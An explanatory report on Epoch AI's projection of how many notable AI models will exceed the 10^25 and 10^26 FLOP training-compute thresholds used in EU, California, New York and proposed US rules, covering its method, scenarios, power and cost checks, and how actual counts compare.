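# Epoch AI's projection of how many AI models will exceed regulatory compute thresholds

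## What did Epoch AI project, and which rules use these thresholds?

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projects how many notable AI models developers will train with more computation than certain thresholds, some of which are set in law. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a public database of AI models, published it on 30 May 2025. The first model in that database to exceed an estimated 10^26 arithmetic operations in training was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI calculated that, if past trends continued, about 10 models would exceed that amount by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by the start of 2030.

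A rule with a fixed compute threshold could cover a few models when it takes effect and hundreds a few years later. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would need either more capacity or a threshold that changes with the technology.

### Training compute as a measure

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training a model takes an enormous number of these operations, which gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the training data. The total number of operations is the model's training compute. The legal thresholds refer to this total, not to FLOP/s, which is the number of operations a chip performs each second.

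Some of the inputs to Epoch AI's projection show roughly how much hardware a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to 990 trillion FLOP a second at 16-bit precision, and training runs typically reach 20% to 60% of that peak speed. At 40%, one H100 running for 100 days performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP. A developer needs roughly 29,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in that time. At $24,000 to $48,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the hardware costs about $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion. A 10^25 FLOP run of the same length needs a tenth as many chips.

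Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance. Epoch AI gives this as one reason for the spread of compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. A developer can also work out a model's training compute before training begins, which isn't possible with test results. California's law relies on this by defining a frontier developer, in the text Counsel Stack reproduces, to include anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold.

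Training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper on these definitions, points out that leading laboratories have trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier ones needed, so a threshold can gradually stop matching the capabilities regulators had in mind.

### The thresholds in law

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. A provider can argue to the European Commission that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class, and it can amend the threshold itself. Since 2 August 2025, providers in the class have had to assess and reduce the risks of their models, report serious incidents and keep the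 models secure.

The 10^26 threshold entered US policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, but the figure remained in use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the compute thresholds in later US bills back to the order.

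A second federal rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, was an export-control regulation of January 2025 that used the same threshold to identify "controlled models". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecast published about five weeks before Epoch AI's, describes a number of requirements that these models faced. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the Framework and would not enforce it. The federal government was therefore applying neither rule when Epoch AI published its projection at the end of that month, so a count of models above 10^26 FLOP was mainly relevant to what lawmakers might do next.

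California acted four months later. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, a "frontier model" under the Act has three features:

- it is designed for generality of output;
- it is adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks;
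- its developer trained it on a broad data set with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

The sum includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. The Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which must also have annual revenues above $500 million, including affiliates, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains. The number of models above the threshold therefore doesn't reliably show how many companies have the full set of duties, because one company may train many such models and a smaller company may train one without meeting the revenue test. The 10^26 threshold does not rise automatically. Skadden's *Landmark California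 AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's law on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The legislature's original version had combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's and New York's.

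No federal statute sets such a threshold, but several proposals in Congress have used 10^26. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would have the Department of Energy test every model above that amount. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, largely keeps the states' definition of a frontier model and adds a revenue test for frontier developers.

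The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Lori Trahan and others, has the most detailed text on this point. It repeats the 10^26 definition and, like California's law, includes compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. An Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, and would have to review it at least every two years. The aim would be to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and no others, allowing for more efficient algorithms and hardware. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to House committees on 23 July 2026.

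Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, by the powers each would give to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. It mentions no compute threshold for any of the three bills, none of which was law on 4 December 2026. The July text shows where some members of Congress wanted to set the threshold, but it is weak evidence of where a statute would set it.

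### The projected counts

Epoch AI sometimes writes "by 2026" and sometimes "by the start of 2027". Both forms appear to refer to the start of the year, since the report gives its median of over 200 models both "by 2030" and "by the start of 2030", and Epoch AI's newsletter of the time also counts to the start of the year. "By 2026" is therefore best read as the start of 2026. On this reading, the projection to compare with a count from December 2026 is the one for the start of 2027, about 30 models. A reader who took "by 2026" to mean the end of that year would use about 10 instead.

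The counts are cumulative, so a model stays in the total after its developer has replaced it. The table gives the counts for the start of each year under Epoch AI's three scenarios, which differ in their assumptions about investment and the number of models. A dash means the report's text gives no figure for that date.

| Threshold | Scenario | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
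| 10^26 FLOP | Conservative | – | about 10 | – | 61 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Median | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 | 235 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Aggressive | – | about 80 | – | 528 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Median | – | – | – | over 100 |

In the median scenario, the total triples during 2026, then grows by a factor of about 2.7 during 2027 and about 1.7 a year after that. The number of models added each year keeps rising, but percentage growth slows.

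The aggressive count is eight to nine times the conservative one in both 2027 and 2030, a wide range for anyone planning the size of a regulator. The range is narrower in terms of timing. The conservative total for 2030, 61 models, falls between the median totals for 2027 and 2028, so even if investment falls short of expectations, the count reaches that level only two to three years later than in the median projection.

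In the median scenario, the first models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after the first above 10^26. The first models above 10^28 FLOP appear in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, in 2028 in the median, and not until 2029 in the conservative. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Every model above 10^26 FLOP also exceeds it, so the number of models over the EU threshold must be at least as high as the totals in the table.

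### What Epoch AI counts

These totals include only models that are publicly known and meet other conditions, so they leave out any system that a company trains and never reveals. California's definition of a frontier model is based on training and does not exclude unrevealed systems.

A model must also be notable, which means meeting at least one of several criteria. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* lists an improvement on the state of the art on a recognised benchmark, more than 1,000 citations, historical relevance, and significant use. The 2025 report adds a large training cost. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes notable models as one subset of a database of more than two thousand models. Other subsets are "frontier models", which were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, and "large-scale models", which took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. Because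 the subsets are defined differently, their counts are not interchangeable.

Third, someone has to be able to estimate the model's training compute. Developers often don't disclose it, and Epoch AI had a figure for only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. Epoch AI expects this gap to have little effect on the projection, because the number of models with known compute has grown faster than the total. Extending both trends to 2030 gives 155 notable models a year and 140 with known compute.

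Finally, the model must involve a distinct training run above the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further, and Epoch AI counts the two as one. This excludes a potentially large number of hard-to-track variants, although Epoch AI accepts that some of them could be significant in their own right and that a law might count each one separately. Whether training runs are added together can also determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. California's law adds the two, so the model counts as a frontier model even though no single run exceeded 10^26. The EU has a separate test for modified models.

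These conditions exclude few models close to the largest training runs, which usually attract notice on release because they cost a great deal and often set records. Smaller models may take years to reach a thousand citations, or never qualify. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those also had a specific compute estimate. The projection extrapolates from models like those 84, so at 10^23 FLOP it would miss roughly three in four models.

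The count of notable models should fall short in the same way at 10^26 FLOP as the largest training runs move past that threshold. In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 2,000-fold over five years. By 2030 the largest run would use more than 1,000 times the threshold, which is about how far the largest run in 2025 was above 10^23 FLOP. If the ratio of all models to notable ones stayed at 324 to 84, the 235 notable models projected for 2030 would correspond to around 900 models in all. Epoch AI makes no such forecast, and the ratio could easily change, but 235 is better read as a low figure for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP than as an estimate of the total.

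## How does the projection turn trends into a number of models?

Epoch AI worked through each future year in the same order. It estimated the training compute of the year's largest run, then how much compute the year's other notable models would use relative to that run. Finally it counted the models above each threshold and added them to the earlier total. The calculation has six inputs:

- investment in the largest training run;
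- hardware price-performance, meaning the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware delivers;
- the duration of the largest run;
- the historical distribution of compute across models;
- the number of models near the frontier, which are those trained with more than 10% of the compute of the largest run so far;
- the total number of notable models released each year.

The conservative, median and aggressive scenarios differ in investment, the number of models near the frontier and the total number of models. They have the same ranges of values for price-performance, duration and the historical distribution.

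### The largest training run

Investment here means the purchase price of the hardware in one computing cluster, including chips, servers, switches and cables. Dividing this by the price per chip gives the number of chips. Multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in training (the utilisation) and the length of the run gives the training compute.

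Epoch AI put the investment at about $3 billion at the start of 2025. At $36,000 per H100, the middle of its price range, that buys about 83,000 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, the calculation is:

83,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP

The result is nearly three times the 10^26 threshold. The $3 billion used to calculate it compares with an estimated $4 billion for the cluster that trained Grok-3. The result is rough. With the highest chip price and the lowest utilisation in Epoch AI's ranges, $3 billion gives about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. With the lowest price, the highest utilisation and faster 8-bit arithmetic, it gives about 1.3 × 10^27, though few runs would combine all these favourable values because utilisation tends to be lower at 8-bit precision.

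Epoch AI expected chip performance to rise about 1.4x a year and chip prices to rise more slowly, so that price-performance improves by about 1.3x a year. In the projection, the duration of the largest training run also grows by about 1.13x a year and investment by about 3x. Multiplying the growth in price-performance, duration and investment gives about 4.4x a year, close to the 4.6x that Epoch AI assumed for training compute.

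This agreement is not independent evidence for the 4.6x figure, because Epoch AI inferred the growth in spending from the trend in training compute. It attributed to investment the growth in compute that hardware and training duration did not explain, which is about 3.1x a year before rounding. The size of future runs therefore depends mainly on whether the compute trend continues.

In *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024), Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024. For models among the ten largest at release, growth was 5.3x a year over the whole period but slowed to about 4.2x after 2018. Epoch AI tested the trend by extending it from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. At 4x a year, the largest training run would have reached 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and at 5x it would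 have reached 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The choice between 4x and 5x still matters for a long projection, because after five years the largest run would be three times as large at the faster rate.

The projection assumes that training runs lengthen by 1.13x a year, which is slower than past growth. When Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into its components, it found that training time had risen 1.53x a year. In a separate analysis, it put the rise at 1.4x a year for the largest language models since 2020. That analysis also estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can use better chips and algorithms, and that training times would reach this limit around 2027. The projection's rate falls between no growth, if competition forces frequent releases, and initial growth of 31% a year.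 At 1.13x a year, a 100-day run grows to about 184 days by 2030. A nine-month run would use only about 1.5 times as much compute as a 184-day run, so even a large error in the assumed run length would have a small effect.

More recent data show no slowdown in these trends. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5x a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023, faster than the projection assumed.

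### From the largest run to all the others

To count models, Epoch AI also needed to know how much less compute other models use than the largest training run. It fitted a trend line to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 and recorded how far each model lay above or below the line. It then rescaled these gaps so that the largest run had a value of 1 and a model with a hundredth as much compute had a value of 0.01. A few models lie near 1, and many lie far below it.

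Epoch AI pooled all 15 years because it found no clear trend in the shape of this distribution. But individual years differ, and using 2010's pattern instead of 2017's can change the projected counts by up to a factor of two.

Epoch AI next adjusted the upper end of the distribution. The median scenario for 2030 has 162 notable models, 11 of them near the frontier, so Epoch AI moved models between compute levels until 11 had values above 0.1, while keeping the total at 162 and leaving the largest run unchanged. This lets a scenario represent a field in which one or two companies are far ahead or dozens are close together.

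The calculation then draws 162 values at random from the adjusted distribution, multiplies each by the compute of the largest run, and counts how many results exceed a given threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning also forecast counts from a distribution of compute, using the same database.

A fixed threshold quickly moves down the distribution of models' training compute. If the compute of the largest run grows 4.6x in a year from the worked example's 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, it reaches about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2026. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is then about 7.5% of that, so most models above it are near the frontier. By 2030, the largest run is so far above the threshold that an ordinary notable model can exceed it too.

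This also explains why percentage growth in the count slows. In the median scenario, the cumulative count rises by about 155 during 2028 and 2029. At the assumed growth rate, developers release roughly 220 to 250 notable models with known compute in those two years, so 60% to 70% of them exceed the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Once nearly all new notable models exceed it, the number added each year can grow only as fast as the number of notable models released each year.

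### The three scenarios

The scenarios differ most in what they assume for 2030:

| Input in 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier | 3 | 11 | 56 |

The median scenario continues past trends. The number of notable models with known compute has grown 18% a year since 2010, and the number near the frontier has grown 11% a year. Epoch AI's figure is 162 models, but elsewhere it extended the same 18% trend and got 140 for 2030. Epoch AI does not explain the gap, which is about one year's growth.

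In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors. Developers finish the clusters already under construction, but spending then levels off. One such cluster, with 400,000 Nvidia chips due by mid-2026, would cost about $17 billion by Epoch AI's calculation. Only one or two developers keep spending at the highest level, so the number of models near the frontier stays at its historical median of three. The total number of models rises by three or four a year instead of by a percentage. Linear growth fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than exponential growth does, but exponential growth fits better when the data start in 2000. Epoch AI combined low investment with high concentration because together they give the lowest plausible count, not because it considered the combination especially likely.

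In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation and trillions of dollars in revenue within a decade. The number of notable models grows 25% a year, as it did from 2010 to 2021. The count has fallen slightly since 2021, but the scenario assumes this is entirely due to late reporting. Some evidence supports this assumption. A copy of the database from a year earlier showed a decline that began sooner, as one would expect if recent years fill in gradually.

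In the aggressive scenario, Epoch AI assumes that 18% of all notable models are near the frontier. It chose this share mainly to match a July 2024 forecast by its own staff, whose 90th-percentile answers averaged 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

Epoch AI consulted its staff again on 24 March 2025. Thirteen of them forecast the investment in the largest training run in 2028 and the number of models near the frontier in 2027, giving a median and an 80% range for each. The scenarios roughly match the average answers. This match is only modest support for the scenarios, because the forecasters worked at Epoch AI, which had compiled the trends, and probably had much of the same data in mind.

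### The power check

The scenarios specify the cost of only the largest cluster, but developers would train many other models at the same time. In the median scenario, all the training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one. Epoch AI therefore added up the projected FLOP for each year, calculated how many of the best available chips would have to run all year to perform them, and multiplied that number by the power each chip draws.

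The first versions of the median and aggressive scenarios required too much electricity in 2030, so Epoch AI lowered both trends. It cut the cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario, and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

After the cuts, training would need about 50 gigawatts (GW) in the median scenario in 2030 (one gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear reactor). Epoch AI expected all AI data centers worldwide to have around 100 GW by then, so training would take half. The aggressive scenario would need 700 GW, about as much as the highest estimate of total AI demand that Epoch AI found, so nearly all of that power would have to go to training, leaving little for research or for running models for users. The hardware would cost up to $13 trillion, almost half of annual US economic output. Epoch AI called this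 plausible but unlikely.

Later figures make the median scenario's power needs look more attainable. Epoch AI calculated that training would need about 1 GW in 2026 in the median scenario and 5 GW in the aggressive one. The 99 large AI data centers that Epoch AI tracked in late 2026 had 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that companies will complete 183 GW of data center capacity in the United States by 2032. That is only about a quarter of what the aggressive scenario needs in 2030, although companies could also use sites in other countries.

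Construction time is another obstacle to a $1 trillion cluster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projects that, at current growth, OpenAI's entire stock of computing hardware would reach about $1 trillion around 2030. If each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, the date moves to around 2035. That analysis covers all of a company's hardware, and training runs could still grow quickly if companies used a larger share of their hardware for training. The aggressive scenario, however, puts $1 trillion of hardware into a single cluster by 2030.

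### Does the median investment path add up?

The median scenario's investment figures are inconsistent. Growth from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years is about 2.3x a year. At 3x a year, $3 billion would become about $730 billion. The power check explains only part of the gap, since even the original $300 billion required growth of 2.5x a year.

If spending grows 2.3x a year, the largest run grows about 3.4x a year instead of 4.6x. Over five years, it becomes about 450 times as large instead of 2,000 times. In the worked example, it reaches about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 instead of 6 × 10^29. The slower growth hardly changes the count of models above 10^26 FLOP, because even at the slower rate the largest run is more than 1,000 times that threshold by 2030. It matters more for higher thresholds, since the largest run reaches 10^28 FLOP about seven months later.

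Other evidence supports the $200 billion figure better than it supports growth of 3x a year. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Rahman and colleagues studied more than 500 computing clusters and found that the hardware cost of the leading ones had grown 1.9x a year. They started from a higher base, the $7 billion that xAI's Colossus had cost by March 2025, and also arrived at $200 billion by June 2030. The leading cluster would then have 2 million chips and need 9 GW of power.

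The computing capacity of the largest single data center has since grown at a rate between the two versions of the median path. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. In the projection, the capacity of the largest cluster grows 3.0x a year if spending rises 2.3x, and 3.9x if spending rises 3x.

The conservative scenario's investment figure already looks too low. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that this site in Memphis had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026 and will have cost $58 billion by early 2027. The scenario's $30 billion for 2030 covers only hardware, so these totals are not directly comparable with it. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus to computing equipment. At that share, the hardware at Colossus 2 would have cost about $24 billion by August 2026 and would pass $30 billion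 by early 2027.

However, a large site does not necessarily produce a large training run. Three companies use Colossus 2, and companies also use data centers to run experiments and serve users. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leading companies spend much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long run. In a summary of its findings from 2026, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 4.6x a year, the run in the worked example would have passed that level in mid-2025 and reached 1.3 × 10^27 by the start of 2026. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate. But if they now divide their hardware among more uses, the projection's link between a cluster's cost and the size of the largest run is weaker than it was in early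 2025.

### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI tested how much each input affects the projected number of models above 10^26 FLOP by moving that input from its lowest to its highest value while holding the others constant.

In the first years, the number of models near the frontier has the largest effect on the count, because the threshold is close to the largest training run and only models near the frontier can exceed it. By 2030 this input hardly matters. A model is counted whether it uses a hundredth or a fifth of the largest run's compute, if both amounts are far above 10^26 FLOP.

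The forecast depends increasingly on the total number of notable models, because 10^26 FLOP goes from being a record in 2025 to being average by 2030. The distribution of compute matters in every year because it determines how many models lie within a given distance of the largest run, and its shape has varied a good deal between years. A forecast for 2027 therefore depends heavily on how many companies keep up with the leader.

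Investment has a smaller but still significant effect. Epoch AI varied it between scenarios anyway because a dollar amount is easier to interpret than a change in the shape of a distribution. Price-performance and duration matter least, which Epoch AI explains by their narrower uncertainty: a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment in 2030. The scenarios' investment figures, $30 billion and $1 trillion, differ by a factor of only 33. This is still well above 10, so the ranking holds, but by a smaller margin than Epoch AI stated.

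### What the 80% intervals cover

Epoch AI gives an 80% confidence interval around the count in each scenario. The interval reflects uncertainty about hardware price-performance, the duration of training runs and the distribution of compute. It excludes uncertainty about investment, the total number of models and the number near the frontier, because Epoch AI fixed those in each scenario.

The median interval therefore shows how far the count might vary if the three scenario inputs turned out exactly as assumed, so it does not have an 80% chance of containing the true count. It is especially easy to misread for 2026 and 2027 because it leaves out uncertainty about the most influential input in those years, the number of models near the frontier. The conservative and aggressive scenarios show how the count changes with that input, but Epoch AI assigned no probability to either of them.

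The intervals and scenarios don't cover every uncertainty. Epoch AI did not model how the inputs affect one another, although high investment could speed up hardware development, and rapid hardware progress could make developers prefer shorter runs. It also left out how better algorithms might affect spending and how regulation might affect the number of models above a threshold. If a developer stopped training just short of 10^26 FLOP to avoid a legal duty, the count would be lower even if every trend in the projection continued.

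## How have actual counts compared with the projection?

Epoch AI's itemised list of large models runs to mid-2025, when only two models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The projection's median scenario was about 10 such models by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Developers have published fewer training details in recent years, so the known total is a minimum, and it is hard to say whether the true count falls short of the projection, or by how much.

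### The back-test

Before publication, Epoch AI tested its method by fitting it to data up to 2022, and again to data up to 2019, and predicting how many new models in 2024 would exceed each of four high compute thresholds. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models using the data up to 2022 and 8.5 using the data up to 2019. Epoch AI took this as some assurance that its projections to 2030 are roughly right, since the 2019 data predate GPT-3 and the large language models that followed.

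Epoch AI tested a simplified method that extended the average growth in training compute, without estimating the largest run from investment and hardware or rebuilding the distribution of compute across models. A good result therefore supports extrapolating the compute trend, but is little evidence for the full six-input calculation. Both versions also predict the same year, so they are not two independent successes.

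An average error is hard to interpret without the size of the counts. *Compute-intensive models*, an Epoch AI table from early 2025, lists at least 11 models released in 2024 with estimated compute above 10^25 FLOP. An error of 5 would be large relative to that count but small relative to a count of 40. The average also doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low. The back-test measured new models per year, while the headline projections are cumulative, so a method that overestimates by five models every year would be 25 too high after five years.

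### A second forecast

Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast provides another comparison. Epoch AI starts with the largest training run and works down to smaller ones, whereas Kumar and Manning start with the total stock of AI compute, project how much of it will go to training, and split that amount among models of different sizes according to past patterns. They then get the number of models of each size from the compute assigned to that size. For example, if 10^27 FLOP went to models of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP each, there would be about five of them.

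Their medians for the cumulative number of models, with 90% intervals in brackets, are:

| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) |

Epoch AI's median projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 is well within the range for the end of 2026. Its conservative figure of 10 is just below the range, and its aggressive figure of 80 is more than twice the upper limit. The agreement between the medians only partly supports them, because both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database. But they could fail for different reasons, since Kumar and Manning's count would be too high if companies moved more compute from training to serving users, and Epoch AI's if the largest training run stopped growing.

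### Models counted so far

The available counts come from different versions of Epoch AI's data:

| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 30 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 uncertain | 2, one of them speculative |
| September 2026 | no total given | at least 3 with published estimates |

The two models above 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 came out in May, so the second model in the April count must have been another whose estimate Epoch AI later lowered or withdrew. The third known model is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

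Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 estimates in the mid-2025 list as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's video model Sora and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no FLOP figure. Epoch AI inferred from these models' performance and their developers' resources that training had probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

The list does not quite match what the projection counts. The projection covers released models with a specific compute estimate, so it would exclude those eight and Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training, leaving 24. It would also exclude OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which the list enters separately, if OpenAI built them on models already counted. But some of the 22 uncertain models may also exceed the threshold. If they all did, the full list would have 55 models above it.

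At 10^25 FLOP, these figures are consistent with Kumar and Manning's forecast. The count of 33 had reached the bottom of their range for the end of 2025 by the middle of that year, and the higher count of 55 is also within the range. The counts fit the projections less well at 10^26 FLOP. The count of three known models equals the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025 and is less than a third of the 10 that Epoch AI projected. It is also far below the 24 to 30 that the two medians give for the end of 2026.

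No comparable public total exists for 2026. On its database page, Epoch AI says it has collected more than 3,500 models but doesn't say how many exceed either threshold. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release. However, its interactive charts leave out models that have no estimate for the quantity plotted, so a flagship model can be in the database but missing from a chart of training compute.

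### How reliable are the compute estimates?

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate training compute when a developer does not report it. The preferred way is to count the operations. For a typical language model, the total is about six times the product of the number of parameters, the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and the number of passes over that data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure.

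The second method uses the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For Grok-3, Epoch AI combined the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s with xAI's statement that the model used about 15 times as much compute as Grok-2.

If neither method is possible, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score across models with known compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

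Errors of this size can change the count. Twelve of the 25 numerical estimates in the mid-2025 list are between the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. *Compute-intensive models* gives GPT-4, which many people treat as the standard example of a 10^25 model, a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4 might fall below the threshold.

The confidence labels are not always consistent either. The estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro is labeled high-precision in the mid-2025 list but speculative in *Compute-intensive models*. In the main database, "Confident" means accurate to within a factor of 3, "Likely" a factor of 10 and "Speculative" a factor of about 31, each with 90% confidence. Grok-3's estimate is labeled "Confident", and even a third of it is above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Claude Opus 4 is less certain to exceed the threshold, because Epoch AI gives a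 probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be an error in the other direction. The mid-2025 list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores, so its true compute would be above 10^26 if that estimate were too low by a factor of 1.6. Its cost suggests that the estimate may be that low. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses rough figures of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of data) and $500 million for Grok 4. If a dollar bought as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for Grok 4, $200 million would correspond to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

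Estimating compute has also become harder as models have changed. Epoch AI used the benchmark method to estimate training compute for several leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It does not apply the method to reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. Epoch AI is therefore more likely to have no estimate for a reasoning model when the developer does not disclose its compute. Newer models also perform better with the same training compute, so estimates based on older models would tend to be too high.

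### Did the largest training runs keep growing?

Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary. Its estimated compute is only about 8% above Grok-3's, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The largest run would have reached about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP by then at the growth rate in the worked example above, or about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP at the slower rate implied by the median scenario's investment figures. Grok 4 was therefore roughly a seventh to a quarter of the projected size.

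The 5x annual growth that Epoch AI reports is an average since 2020, so it could easily include a recent pause. If the largest run was no bigger than Grok 4, fewer other models would exceed 10^26 FLOP. A model would need at least a fifth of Grok 4's compute to be counted, compared with about 7.5% of the largest run's compute in the worked example for the start of 2026.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows that some of the slowdown was real. OpenAI had increased training compute by about 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Transformer calculates that another 100-fold increase would have taken GPT-5's pre-training to 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

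Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI finding a cheaper way to improve its models. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which refines the model afterwards. New techniques for reasoning models then made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer cut pre-training by a factor of ten and get the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one that cost $202 million.

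OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have required more experiments and high-quality training data than OpenAI had time for, given the competition from Anthropic's coding models. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster".

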